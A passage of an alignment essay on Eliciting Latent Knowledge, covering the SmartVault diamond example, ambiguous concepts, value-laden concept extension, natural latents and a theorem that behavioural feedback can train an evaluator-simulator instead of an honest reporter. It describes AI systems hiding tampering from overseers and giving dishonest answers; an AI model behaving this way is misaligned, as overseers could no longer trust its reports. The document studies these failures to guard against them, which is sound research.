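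The first premise, that hard questions can wait, is plausible for most questions about the far future, but less so for questions where waiting amounts to an answer. When ventilators first let doctors keep a patient's heart beating after her brain had permanently stopped working, the existing concept of death did not settle whether she was alive. While people debated the question, doctors had to either leave the machine on, treating her as alive, or switch it off, treating her as dead. The plan works only if such questions are rare or people can live with provisional answers.

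The second premise, that well-being is easy to recognise when things go well, is more plausible for some terms than for others. It is very plausible for "alive", since nobody watching people commute, argue and cook dinner wonders whether they are living. "Healthy" has more doubtful cases, and "happy" has them everywhere. A guard who likes her colleagues and hates her hours may not know whether she is happy, even if nothing unusual has gone wrong in her life. Christiano and his co-authors could reply that they mean something cruder, such as that people are obviously not miserable or under duress. That claim is easier to believe, but it gives less assurance, because a future could meet this standard and still be disappointing.

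The step from "something has gone wrong" to "the AI need not answer correctly" works only if somebody notices that the case is unclear. The training rule permits the reporter to answer "yes" when asked whether people are fine in an unclear future. If it does, a search for plans that get a "yes" will accept that future as readily as a good one. One could ask the reporter directly whether it is clear that people are fine, but Christiano and his co-authors put more weight on a different kind of question.

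### Asking why things look normal

Suppose the predicted video shows a guard at her desk, looking much as she did yesterday. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in why the picture looks like that. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met her needs and kept her safe, she carried on with her life, and a working camera recorded it. Other histories could produce the same video:

- the footage does not come from the camera
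- the camera works but points at a moving picture
- the figure at the desk is an automaton
- a person is there, but she is an actor trained to look happy
- the original guard is there, but tiny computers control some of her neurons

They require ELK to distinguish the ordinary history from all of these, but not to describe the others. They would accept the answer that a double resembles the guard by chance, even if someone had kidnapped the guard and left the double, because that answer is enough to tell the owner that the ordinary explanation is false.

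The distinction is often clear because faking takes work. A screen can show anything, so if it shows a guard doing her job, someone arranged the details, which nobody had to do in the ordinary history. This fixes the weak step in the argument from ambiguity. Even if nobody can say whether the figure at the desk counts as the guard, "she looks the same because nothing unusual happened" can be plainly false, and the training rule penalizes plainly false answers.

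They try out the idea on four border cases, and it does better on some than on others.

The first is their version of the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose owners replace it plank by plank. An AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, while people think of solid objects that persist. Someone asks whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago. The AI should say yes, even though its model contains no lasting chair, because being the same chair is how people explain why the thing at 7:06 looks just like the thing at 7:05. If someone had swapped the chair for an identical one in between, it would be unambiguously wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing happened to it. That explanation would be just as wrong if someone had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, though people might well disagree about whether to call it the same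 chair.

Here, asking about history avoids the indeterminate question. This also works for the repaired diamond, which looks as it did because the AI chose atoms that would make it look that way. An owner worried about theft learns what he needs to know from this history, but an owner who wants to know whether this is still the stone his grandmother wore may know the whole history and still not know what to say.

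In the second case, a man called Bob has tiny machines in his brain. Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because the machines nudged a neuron. Christiano and his co-authors would still accept "randomness" as the explanation, because people don't expect a better one for a random pick and understand the chemistry of tiny machines no better than the detailed chemistry of neurons. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". People do have an explanation for this answer, which is that he knows the capital and is answering honestly. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and is working out the answer for him, it is unambiguously wrong to say that he answered "Paris" because he learned it at school.

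So in the Paris case nobody has to decide whether the hollowed-out Bob is still Bob. In the case of the 7, however, the method gives no warning, and Christiano and his co-authors leave the danger of such influence to a separate proposal about subtle manipulation. Most of what people do falls between these two cases. If Alice asks Bob which of two job offers he will take, she expects him to have reasons, but she also expects some chance in how he weighs them. If the machines tip a close decision, the explanation "he preferred the shorter commute" may be true but incomplete.

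The third case concerns a strawberry that an AI has made on a plate from scratch. It is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so ELK does not have to settle whether this is one. People can instead ask how it got there. If someone picked it from a plant, they can ask about the plant, then about the seed the plant grew from, and so on back to something that was clearly a strawberry plant and existed before the AI did anything odd. For a manufactured strawberry, this questioning fails at the first step, since the best available explanation may be that something happened which people can't understand. Christiano and his co-authors contrast this approach with methods that would teach an AI to recognise strawberry-like patterns of atoms, and they hope to check in a similar way that human reflection is working as it should.

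Tracing a strawberry's history avoids the question of what counts as a strawberry for anyone who wants one that grew. But in the example, someone asked the AI to make one from scratch, so they already know it was manufactured. Tracing its history doesn't help them tell a good copy from a bad one. The question of what belongs in a category comes up again whenever people want something new.

In the last case, an AI knows about viruses while people blame flu on miasma. Christiano and his co-authors say they would never accept this as a serious counterexample to an ELK method, because the concept of miasma is too poor to support unambiguous statements, and working out what the reporter should say would require philosophy. Their intuition is still that if ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only way people explain such clusters, the reporter should say that miasma was present,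 because such clusters do have a real cause. If a bioterrorist used the guest list to poison everyone on it, they think the reporter should say there was no miasma, because the poisoning only resembles the usual pattern.

Here the causal history helps us choose a meaning for "miasma". We can charitably take the word to refer to whatever normally produces the clusters of illness, but this is still a choice. Suppose the guests caught the virus from a shared cup. The reporter says "yes, miasma", and the host airs the room and puts the cup back on the shelf. The host would have done better with a "no", or with an explanation of viruses, which narrow elicitation does not offer. So this reading only postpones the problem of the indeterminate question until someone teaches people a better concept.

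### Is sameness out there in the diamond?

All of these cases depend on telling an unclear question apart from a clear question whose answer people can't find out. In the thread under ARC's announcement, Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, described a question as narrow if the state of the world always resolves it. He wrote that whether the vault really contains a diamond is not ambiguous, although whether a person could detect the diamond may be, since there could be a convincing fake or tiny robots that filter what she sees. He suggested thinking of the first question as an empirical claim about diamonds.

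The claim is false if it covers every physically possible state, because one can imagine a heap of carbon atoms halfway through assembly into a diamond. It is much more plausible if it covers only the states that vault owners will encounter. But a powerful AI's plans affect which states those are, so the claim could fail for the next vault even if it has held for every vault so far.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, replied that the phrase captured some of his worries. If it matters how people define a property like "the same diamond", he wrote, it is a mistake to assume the sameness is "out there in the diamond", especially when an optimization process seeks out the cases where the details of the human model make a difference. He had no objection to picking a set of judgements at which people are basically competent and eliciting the knowledge relevant to those, but he worried about assuming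 that people are competent at every judgement of interest until something goes wrong.

Steiner is right about sameness, and Christiano and his co-authors partly agree, since they wouldn't insist on a verdict about the chair either. His worry has less force for the question of whether there is a diamond in the room. Christiano's comment in the thread helps to explain why. He didn't think it quite right to divide states into those that people understand and those they don't. One could imagine a building with a normal room, where every question is easy, and a crazy room, where every question is hard, but in reality the strangeness is mixed in with everything else. He preferred to call particular properties ambiguous or unambiguous in a given state. After a strange night in the vault, it can be unambiguous whether a diamond is on the pedestal but ambiguous whether it is the same one.

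If people pick a property that is unambiguous in the situation, they can say what the right answer is without mentioning values. The restriction therefore secures the definition claim, but almost by construction, because it excludes the questions that could be counterexamples. People also have to check for ambiguity again in each new situation.

Ramana Kumar questioned Xu's claim that it is unambiguous whether the state contains a diamond but ambiguous whether a person could detect it from any set of observations. Kumar thought that these were the same kind of ambiguity, or at least that this depended on what "any set" includes. People do not observe passively, so a person might have to disable the robots that filter her view to find out whether the diamond is there. If the observations she makes afterward count, she could detect it after all. Some observations may also be unavailable because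 nobody can carry out the necessary intervention. Kumar thought it would be instructive to rewrite the whole discussion without words like "possible" and "can".

Christiano answered that they had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but that it was easy to construct examples in which the diamond unambiguously stayed in the room and no sequence of human actions would reveal it. In a toy universe, we could understand exactly which features of the world normally cause people's beliefs about diamonds. We could then say whether those features are present in a given situation, even if the people inside the toy universe can never check.

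The example answers Kumar on the main point, because it shows what could make an answer right apart from anyone's ability to discover it. But it depends on someone who sees the toy universe from outside. The owner of a real vault has no such view, and the thought experiment that gives him unlimited evidence implicitly gives him that view too. This seems harmless for diamonds, but it is less clear for a concept like miasma, because someone who saw everything from outside would probably stop using the word.

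Christiano defended working without a definition on the grounds that the algorithms plainly fail in clear cases, which is also the reason he and his co-authors give for leaving "knows" undefined. If every counterexample had involved a borderline case, firming up the concepts would have been important. He admitted that precise definitions might still help solve the problem, and that the existing counterexamples might have flaws the team had not recognised.

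### Grey areas and what matters

Researchers may be able to do without a line between clear and unclear cases, but a search procedure will reach the boundary between them. Suppose, with invented figures, that labellers are sure a diamond is the same if the AI has replaced less than 5% of its atoms and sure it is different above 90%. In between, the reporter is not penalised for saying "the same", so a plan that replaces 85% of the atoms and sells the originals may get through. Asking labellers to mark the edge of the grey area does not solve this, because that edge is no sharper than the one between "the same" and "different".

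The vagueness of the edge matters less than it might, though, because the labellers can stay well away from it. Declining to judge a doubtful case loses some training data but doesn't teach the reporter anything false. There is also usually a clearer question to ask. Whether the AI has swapped any of the stone's atoms for others has a plain answer at both 85% and 6%. So the owner can protect himself without knowing where the grey area starts, as long as he thinks of the clearer question.

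Taken literally, though, the clearer question may be too sensitive. A cleaner who wipes the pedestal may rub a few atoms off the diamond. The owner doesn't want an alarm each time, so he has to decide which departures from the ordinary history are worth knowing about, and that is partly a judgement about values. Christiano and colleagues make the same judgement when they require a counterexample to show a model hiding something that matters. Their description of the ordinary history also includes the AI meeting people's "needs", and people could disagree about what those are.

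For now this does little harm, because the failures they judge, such as kidnapping and fake video, obviously matter. They also require the two answers in a counterexample to differ by much more than any uncertainty about the quantity in question or ambiguity in its definition, which rules out a disagreement about the cleaner's cloth. This supports the order claim as long as a team has such clear failures to work on.

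Christiano and his co-authors think that a method with no unambiguous failures may be good enough for safe deployment. The remaining disputes would be over whether the model hid anything important, and whoever decides whether to deploy despite them would be making a value judgement.

### When unusual histories become ordinary

New technology is a greater problem for the idea that ambiguity is a warning sign. In one of the alarming histories on their list, tiny computers control some of a person's neurons. But surgeons have treated Parkinson's disease for decades with implanted electrodes that change how nearby neurons fire, and many patients are much better for it. If the vault's guard has such an implant, her steady hands have an unusual cause, but nothing has gone wrong. Artificial organs and lab-grown food may produce many more such cases, and the more an AI helps people change their lives,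 the less often "the ordinary reason" will explain why those lives are going well.

One reply is to choose carefully which facts need an ordinary explanation. The guard's hands are steady for an unusual reason, but she appears on the video for the usual reason, that she is sitting in front of a working camera. A reporter that can confirm this has ruled out the screens and the automata, but it doesn't help the owner with changes to the guard herself. To tell a treatment from an intrusion, he needs to know whether she understood the implant and agreed to it. Those are mostly factual questions, but he asks them because he already thinks that consent matters.

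Xu gave a different reply in the forum thread. He expected that the world might become strange much faster than people could understand it, and he saw this as a reason to want narrow answers. People could use them to give AI systems an incentive to provide humans with a "locally understandable environment in which to deliberate". On this view, the rest of the world can become very strange, because ambiguity has to remain a warning sign only in the surroundings of the people deliberating. They can let new things in as they come to understand them.

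This premise is weaker and easier to defend than the claim that in a good future it is always clear whether people are alive and well. But it makes the sufficiency claim depend on how long such surroundings can last. If people let in only what they understand, they will refuse or delay some treatments they would later have been glad of, and the doctor at the ventilator may not have time to wait. The restriction to unambiguous questions does not secure the sufficiency claim, because people still have to deal with the questions the reporter does not have to answer.

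## The argument that extending a concept takes values

A reporter trained only on clear cases will eventually face an unclear one, and any answer it gives will extend a human concept to a situation that no human has labelled. Miles (2022) argued in *Robert Miles's Shortform*, under the heading "Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values", that a reporter cannot learn to do this in the way people would. He credited the idea to conversations with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Adam Shimi.

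Miles describes a dataset that includes questions like "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" and deliberately leaves out questions about values, like "Should we go ahead with this plan?". But a plan could lead to a situation so strange that people's existing concepts no longer work. People revise their concepts in such situations, and Miles claims that how they revise them depends on what they value. A system trained on this dataset could therefore learn people's current concepts perfectly and still be unable to predict how they would revise them.

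This argument applies even to a direct translator that knows where every atom is, because people have not yet decided what their word should mean in the new situation.

In 2022, Flint, Shimi and Miles described their search for a proof in *Implications of automated ontology identification*. They give the example of a paragliding event whose organisers sorted pilots into licensed and unlicensed. The organisers had legal and practical reasons for the distinction, but whether a given pilot held a licence was a matter of fact. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers had reason to treat the newcomer like a licensed pilot if they mainly wanted to prevent crashes, but not if they mainly wanted to stay within the law. According to the post, fitting the newcomer in was easy, but it meant choosing between several sensible ways of updating a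 concept.

### A reporter that never wrongly says yes

The attempted proof starts from a question that has a yes-or-no answer in every case in some set *C*. Inside *C* is a smaller set *E* of easy cases, which people can answer perfectly and can recognise as easy. People label a finite number of cases from *E*. An algorithm then searches for a reporter that reads the predictor's intermediate results and answers the question, and it must give two guarantees:

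- *Safety.* If the labels contain no errors, the reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no". It may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
- *Generalisation.* The reporter answers "yes" in at least one case outside *E*.

Either guarantee is easy to give without the other. A reporter that always answers "no" is perfectly safe, and one that answers at random will generalise. The algorithm only has to work on predictors whose intermediate results are close enough to the answer for a simple function to extract it. Without this condition the task could be hopeless, for instance if the predictor were an enormous lookup table.

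Suppose such an algorithm exists, and the easy cases in the SmartVault are the plans that use only one actuator. The algorithm finds a reporter that answers "yes" to some plan that uses two. Since the reporter never wrongly says "yes", people can add this plan to their labelled cases without checking it. They train another predictor, perhaps on sound instead of video, and run the algorithm again on the larger set, which yields at least one more plan. They keep all the reporters and count the answer as "yes" if any of them says "yes". The combined answer is still safe because no reporter wrongly says "yes".

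If people can always find a suitable predictor while any cases remain, the process can stop only when the easy set has grown to fill *C*. By then the reporters between them answer every case in *C* correctly. Flint, Shimi and Miles showed that the process could not stop before that point, but not that it would reach it.

They then asked what happens if *C* includes cases that call for a revision of the concept "diamond". In such a case the reporter would be judging whether an extension of the concept is good enough for people's purposes, which it cannot do without knowing those purposes. But every label was an answer to a value-neutral question, and they could see no good explanation of where the information about values came from. They concluded that no algorithm can give both guarantees from a finite set of easy cases, but admitted that this part of the argument was informal and that they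 had found no contradiction.

The conclusion applies only to automatic methods. People could still study a model piece by piece and work out how their concepts appear in it. According to the post, an exact emulation of someone's brain could also extend a concept on that person's behalf, because the two would share values.

### Two concepts of the same diamond

The vault's owner wants a reporter that can tell him whether the stone on the pedestal is the same diamond he left there. He labels many nights. On some, nothing happened, so the stone has its original atoms and has stayed in place. On the others, a thief replaced it with another diamond, so the stone there now has different atoms and has not been there the whole time. At least two concepts fit all his labels. On the *same matter* concept, the stone is his diamond if it has the same atoms as the one he left. On the *unbroken stay* concept,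 it is his diamond if a diamond has been in that spot without a gap.

| What happened | Original atoms? | In place throughout? | Same matter | Unbroken stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Same | Same |
| A thief swapped the stone | No | No | Different | Different |
| The AI swapped every atom, one at a time | No | Yes | Different | Same |

More nights of the first two kinds will never separate the concepts. Let *M* be the hypothesis that the owner means same matter and *U* the hypothesis that he means unbroken stay. By Bayes' rule,

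P(*M* | labels) / P(*U* | labels) = [P(labels | *M*) / P(labels | *U*)] × [P(*M*) / P(*U*)].

Both hypotheses predict every label equally well, so the first ratio on the right stays at 1 however many nights of data the learner gets. The learner's odds between *M* and *U* therefore never change.

A more varied dataset would help a little. Suppose a thief takes the stone and brings it back the next day. Almost everyone would say that the owner has his diamond again, and this label rules out unbroken stay. But it doesn't rule out a similar concept that only requires the stone to have held together as one object, wherever it went. That concept still disagrees with same matter about the one-by-one swap.

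To separate them, someone has to label the swap. An owner who uses the diamond to cut glass cares about its hardness, and the new carbon is as hard as the old, so he has no reason to stop calling the stone his. An owner who keeps it because his grandmother wore it may care about provenance and answer that it is no longer his diamond, because none of what she wore is left. He may also not mind, since people feel attached to heirlooms that a jeweller has largely rebuilt. The two owners can agree on all the physical facts and still give different labels. Either label therefore brings a preference into the dataset, even though the question is as factual as the others.

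### Whether the argument needs its limit

Several people who commented on the post objected to its use of repetition. One of them used another example from the post, in which a reporter has to say whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, and supposed that the easy essays are simple ones under 100,000 characters. Each new reporter differs from the last only in that it can delete one more blank space from the end of an essay that is too long. Each round adds essays that the reporters can handle, and the rounds can go on forever, but they only ever produce reporters that strip blanks off the ends of easy essays and have learned nothing about hard ones.

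So a guarantee of at least one new case per round is too weak to ensure that the reporters cover all of *C*. One of the post's authors replied that the guarantee might have to cover some share of the remaining cases. If every round solved a tenth of the remaining cases, less than 1% would be left after 44 rounds, but that is a much stronger assumption.

Errors are another difficulty. A commenter imagined a vault with 20 on-off actuators, giving about a million possible plans, and a reporter that is wrong about once in a thousand. If the process adds plans one by one, it is practically certain to add a wrong one. One could instead train several reporters on different sensors and accept a "yes" only when they all agree. This works if their errors are independent. But reporters that all learned from the owner's ordinary nights could all have learned the concept of unbroken stay, in which case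 their agreement about the one-by-one swap would not be evidence of anything.

The deepest objection is that extrapolation cannot create information. A learner that has drawn every justified conclusion from its labels gains nothing by generating new labels from them. One commenter therefore suggested dropping the repetition. It is enough to describe two settings that have the same easy labels but different right answers to some further case, because a reporter that must be safe in both cannot say "yes" to that case.

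The author who replied shared the intuition that repetition could not add anything, but thought the rounds might be steps in computing what the original labels already implied, and nobody had shown how much they implied. He also thought the two-settings argument would rule out learning that does happen. Any collection of labelled cat and dog photographs also fits questions unrelated to cats and dogs, yet classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs.

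The commenters were right that the limit is unnecessary, since the two diamond concepts make the point without it. But the reply about cats and dogs still matters. Classifiers learn the concept people had in mind because something besides the labels favours it, so Miles's claim depends on whether something similar would favour the right extension of "the same diamond".

### A true boundary or a simple one

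One commenter traced the values to the assumptions. Assuming that a true boundary exists, and that the reporters keep approaching it without ever crossing it, amounts to assuming that the missing information is available. Another thought that the set *C* had changed its meaning partway through the post. At first it contains only cases where the question has an objective answer, which would exclude a diamond ground to dust. If *C* stays like that, a reporter can answer correctly on all of it without knowing anything about values. If *C* also includes cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt, there was never much reason to believe that suitable predictors would always be found.

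This is a good objection to the attempted proof. It doesn't refute Miles's own claim, which was about extending concepts beyond the clear cases, but it limits the claim to such extensions. It also means someone has to know where *C* ends.

A preference for simple concepts might help a learner extend a concept where labels can't. Even if all the unlicensed and inexperienced pilots at the paragliding event happened to be called John, Sarah or Kelly, no sensible learner would conclude that the organisers were sorting people by name. The commenter who gave this example also mentioned networks that generate pictures of faces, which produce faces that were not in their training data and rarely produce anything else. This looks a lot like generalisation with safety. The reply was that such a network was built to generate faces well, whereas a reporter is more like someone trying to use the network's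 inner workings to tell whether the person in a photograph is lying.

In the diamond case, it is not clear which concept is simpler. The predictor in the ELK report that has a variable for every point in space can easily check whether there has been a diamond at one spot all along, but it would need a lot of computation to follow each carbon atom. A predictor that stores a list of particles and their paths would find the original atoms more easily. Preferring simplicity would therefore settle the choice of concept, but the result would depend on how engineers built the predictor and not on what the owner values about the diamond.

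### Ontological crises and model splintering

The problem of carrying a concept into a new model of the world predates ELK. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines it for an agent's own goals. The designers write the agent's goal in terms of its first model of the world, or ontology. If the agent later adopts a better ontology, the goal may have no clear meaning there, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands through the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and it has to work out what its goal now requires.

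An agent can avoid such crises if its goal refers only to its own inputs, because these stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejected this solution because an agent's builders care about the world, and inputs are only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. The ELK report makes the same objection to a reporter that looks only at the video.

His own method looks for a function *φ* from states of the new model to states of the old one. If *U* is the old utility function, the agent can then score a new state *x* by *U*(*φ*(*x*)). He wanted to find *φ* using only the structure of the two models. He also looked for a second function in the opposite direction, and chose the pair so that each model could predict, as accurately as possible, what the other would predict about sensor readings and the results of actions.

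He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or somewhere in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. A simple search for *φ*, run ten times from random starting points, matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one. It matched the new middle square to each of the two old inner squares with a probability of about one half. The agent's new goal was still to stand at the right end, which agrees with most people's intuition.

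De Blanc mentioned in passing that one could, at a stretch, send the agent to the square next to the right end, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought. This is the diamond problem again. "The right end" and "three steps from the left end" are the same square in a corridor of four squares but different squares in a corridor of five. His method picks the end because the agent's sensors respond to ends. If the agent had wanted to be three steps from a heater on the left wall, the method would have sent it to the wrong square.

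Suppose the agent's goal had instead been in the middle of the old corridor, on the second square. By the same *φ*, the second square of the new corridor would be worth 1 and the third about 0.5. The third square scores 0.5 because the structure of the two models leaves open whether it counts, not because the agent is uncertain where it is. To settle whether it counts, one would have to ask what the second square was for. De Blanc presented the method as a first attempt that would not scale to large models, and suggested finding out how humans reinterpret their values when their own view of the world changes.

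In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, called a wider version of the problem "model splintering". An approach looks safe in one imperfect model of the world, and then the people or machines using it move to a broader model in which its concepts no longer have a definite meaning. A change in circumstances is enough to cause this, even if the agent discovers no new physics, as happened to the concept of death when ventilators arrived.

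### Concepts that the world marks out

If the structure of the world favoured some concepts over others, a learner and its teachers might extend a word in the same way without relying on anyone's values. Wentworth has worked on this idea for years. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, his 2021 project plan, proposes that the information about a system that is relevant far away from it is usually much smaller than a full description of the system, and that people's ordinary concepts summarise this information. It also proposes that many kinds of mind will learn to use roughly the same summaries. He described the hypothesis as an empirical claim that nobody yet had the tools to test.

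*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result about when translation between two minds is certain to be possible. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. They give the same probabilities to everything they could observe in two parts of it, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but they may explain these observations with different latent variables. Each latent variable must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that once its value is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. Alice wants to be sure that the value of her variable follows from the value of Bob's, whichever mediating variable Bob uses.

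She can be sure of this exactly when her variable also satisfies redundancy, meaning that either part alone is enough to work out its value. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is nearly one. A small sample from either side of the container is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, and once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules on one side gives almost no information about the motion on the other.

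Alice's variable carries only information that is present in both parts. Bob's variable must include everything the two parts have in common, or his explanation would be incomplete, so his variable contains hers. For the converse, Bob could use *X*₁ as his variable, because once *X*₁ is known, it has nothing to add about *X*₂. He could also use *X*₂. If Alice's variable follows from Bob's whichever variable he uses, it must follow from either part alone, which is redundancy.

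The result also holds approximately. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The same side nearly always wins both batches, so after seeing either batch, she has an average of about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the other, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who thinks in terms of the coin's bias rather than winners would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

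The concept "diamond" probably meets this standard well. Any sizeable chip of the stone is enough to tell that it is crystalline carbon, and once you know that, the details of one corner help little in predicting those of another. This is a good reason to expect the predictor's state to contain something close to what people mean when they ask whether there is a diamond in the room.

"Same matter" is a poor candidate for a natural latent. Carbon atoms of the same isotope are physically identical, so nobody can tell by inspecting the stone this morning whether its atoms were there last night. Inspecting the stone at either time reveals something more like its pattern of cuts and flaws, which a careful atom-by-atom swap preserves. So if we used natural latents to decide what "the same diamond" means, the swapped stone would probably count as the same diamond. An owner who cares about having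 the stone his grandmother wore could fairly reply that this was not what he was asking.

Natural latents also do not exist for every pair of observables, and the theorem applies only if Alice and Bob agree in their predictions. Even then, they have to find out which words go with which variables. A search for clever plans tends to find situations where things that used to go together no longer do, and a variable that was natural in the training cases may stop being natural there.

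People disagree about how many human concepts are natural. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth put a probability of about 10–20% on the view, which he attributes to MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, that powerful AI systems will have concepts that are alien to people in the places that matter. He thought that if this was true, people could not even get an AI to follow instructions faithfully, because the instructions would lose their meaning when translated into the AI's concepts.

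A reply, evidently Yudkowsky's, was more specific. He would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected human concepts about action to match the AI's less well, and the worst match to be for what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. "Easy to understand" is one, since an AI that has nothing like effort may have no use for it. He also considered human values heavily reflective. Another commenter offered "marriage" as a non-reflective concept, but somebody objected that a Catholic priest and a civil registrar can disagree about whether two people were ever married, depending on how much weight each gives to religion and to law. The paragliding organisers were in a similar position.

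Another comment in that discussion suggests an answer to the question Flint, Shimi and Miles asked. An AI that predicts people well probably has to represent what they value, and perhaps what they would come to value if they thought longer, because both affect what people do. The predictor learned from much more than the labels, which contain nothing about values. If the owner appears in its data, the predictor's state may already imply that he would be upset to hear about the atoms.

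This weakens the argument that the reporter has no source for the information. But the reporter still has to find the information in the predictor's state and use it, and the labels don't reward it for doing so. It would also have to choose between what the owner would say this morning and what he would say after thinking about it for a year.

### Refusing to answer

The reporter could decline to judge cases too unlike its training data. One commenter suggested that if every pilot in the data had either both a licence and experience or neither, a system should notice this and refuse to judge a pilot with only one of them. The same rule would make it refuse to judge the one-by-one swap. This rule is the learner's counterpart to the narrow version of ELK, and it seems to answer Miles completely.

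The post had already addressed this. To stop extending a concept at the right point, a system has to know when its users would want to revise the concept. People have most reason to revise a concept when it no longer serves their goals, so knowing when to stop already requires knowledge of those goals.

One author defended this in the comments with a story about a pet dog. A surgical robot finds a plan that would leave the dog mirror-imaged, down to its molecules. The dog would then starve, because its body could not use any food on Earth. Moving or rotating the dog would be fine, and so would mirroring a diamond, so the reporter cannot tell from the geometry alone that it should object to mirroring the dog. The author argued that the reporter needs to notice when a case is unusual with respect to what people value.

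The story proves less than the author wanted. It is a plain fact that the dog will starve, and the predictor may well know it. He granted that asking whether the dog could eat would expose the plan. The reporter could also refuse to call any mirrored object normal, including diamonds. He agreed that such refusals would be good, but doubted that one could build a reporter that makes them without knowing a lot about values. Hard-coding mirror images as forbidden would only move the problem to the next example.

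The more features the reporter checks, the more often such caution would stop it from answering. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 features always went together in training, and that in a new case each has an independent 5% chance of departing from the pattern. The chance that none departs is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a reporter that gave no answer whenever any feature departed would fail to answer in more than 99% of new cases. To be useful, it has to ignore most departures, such as the pilots' names, and respond to a few.

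That choice is partly about values, but a rough version may be enough. Another commenter expected that any set of training cases is part of a larger set, such as the cases that follow logically from the training cases, where the extension is safe on fairly weak assumptions. He also thought that the main worry in ELK was the many clear questions whose answers people can't check. A reporter can err on the side of refusing to answer these without knowing much about its owner.

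### The data claim after the argument

Miles's argument suggests why children may be a poor guide to what a reporter can learn, even though the ease with which they learn a word like "harm" from clear cases seemed to support the data claim. A child already shares most of the wants that led people to have the word, and hears corrections for years. A reporter has only the labels, its built-in preferences and whatever it can find in the predictor. The labels are therefore not enough to settle a question like whether the repaired stone is the same diamond, and adding more doesn't help unless some of them reflect what the owner cares about.

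The argument doesn't apply to the question of whether the stone is a diamond or a glass copy, because the owner's concept covers both possibilities. So it doesn't challenge the definition and order claims for such questions. Whether a team could limit itself to questions of this kind depends on how often a method of specifying values would require answers about stones like the repaired one.

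## What proofs and experiments show about recovering truth from models

A reporter can fail the owner of the SmartVault in two ways. It can miss an answer that exists, as with the glass copy, or confidently answer a question that has no answer, as with the repaired stone. A method that fixes the first failure might not fix the second. Researchers have mostly studied questions that have answers, and there is now a theorem about such questions.

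### A proof that perfect feedback is not enough

Friedl and colleagues formulate ELK using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and the score it receives. In their main example, a system answers questions about the weather. It receives a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, along with a question *Q* that names one variable, and gives an answer *D*. Nobody measures sunshine, *Y*, but it affects the measurements, so the system may be able to infer it. The developers cannot check answers about sunshine, so the training score cannot depend directly on *Y*.

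The diagram represents a change in circumstances, such as a move to a hotter country, as a new probability distribution for some of the variables. The developers train the system on some distributions, and it later encounters others. A system is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its answers get the highest possible expected score under each of them.

To define honesty, Friedl and colleagues distinguish the true model of the environment from the system's own model of it. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of *Y*. An answer *y* is honest if the system's own model makes no other value more probable, given what the system observes:

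P(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ P(*Y* = *y′* | observations) for every *y′*.

A football referee who trusts a linesman with a 99% record and repeats one of his rare mistakes is honest, because he says what he believes, but not truthful, because what he says is false. Developers can reward truthful answers wherever they can check them, but they cannot see what a system believes. Friedl and colleagues prove that a capable system's honest answers are also truthful if its observations are enough to identify the right answer, because its best guess will then be correct.

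Rewarding true answers can fail to produce honest ones when circumstances change. Suppose an engineer trains a system by labelling code as correct or faulty, and gets every label right. Later the system sees code with bugs too subtle for her to find. Let *Y* be whether the code works, *E* her verdict and *D* the system's answer. One score, *U*, gives a point when *D* is the most probable value of *Y*. Another, *Ũ*, gives a point when *D* equals *E*. She is always right in training, so the same answers maximise both scores there. A system that maximises *Ũ* perfectly everywhere therefore also maximises *U* in training, but it will later call the subtly faulty code correct because she would.

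The theorem follows from this construction. Suppose the evaluator never errs in training but would err under some other distribution, and the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable systems. Training may then produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest system. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, then under some technical conditions every robustly capable system is dishonest.

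The simulator here is ARC's human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be human. ARC argued from examples, and the theorem generalizes the point. It also refutes the data claim if that claim is meant as a guarantee.

The theorem does not refute the claim that such data are usually enough in practice, because it does not put a probability on getting the simulator, which could turn up nearly always or almost never. According to the paper's abstract, no strategy that gives feedback only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system. The theorem also requires indifference, meaning that, for all the developers know, training might produce either system. But neural networks learn some functions more easily than others. If developers knew that their algorithm reached the honest system first, the theorem would not apply, even though their feedback still depended only on behaviour.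 Friedl and colleagues also suggest providing feedback with interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings. None of these ways around the theorem requires a theory of what is good.

The theorem covers only questions that have answers, because every question in the framework names a variable and every variable has a value. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system share the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. They acknowledge this as a limitation and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that has no counterpart in one's own model.

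One could try to add the repaired diamond to the framework with a variable "same diamond" whose values are "yes" and "no". That assumes a hidden boundary exists, as epistemicists believe. A third value, "unsettled", would avoid the assumption, but somebody would have to write the rule for when the variable takes that value.

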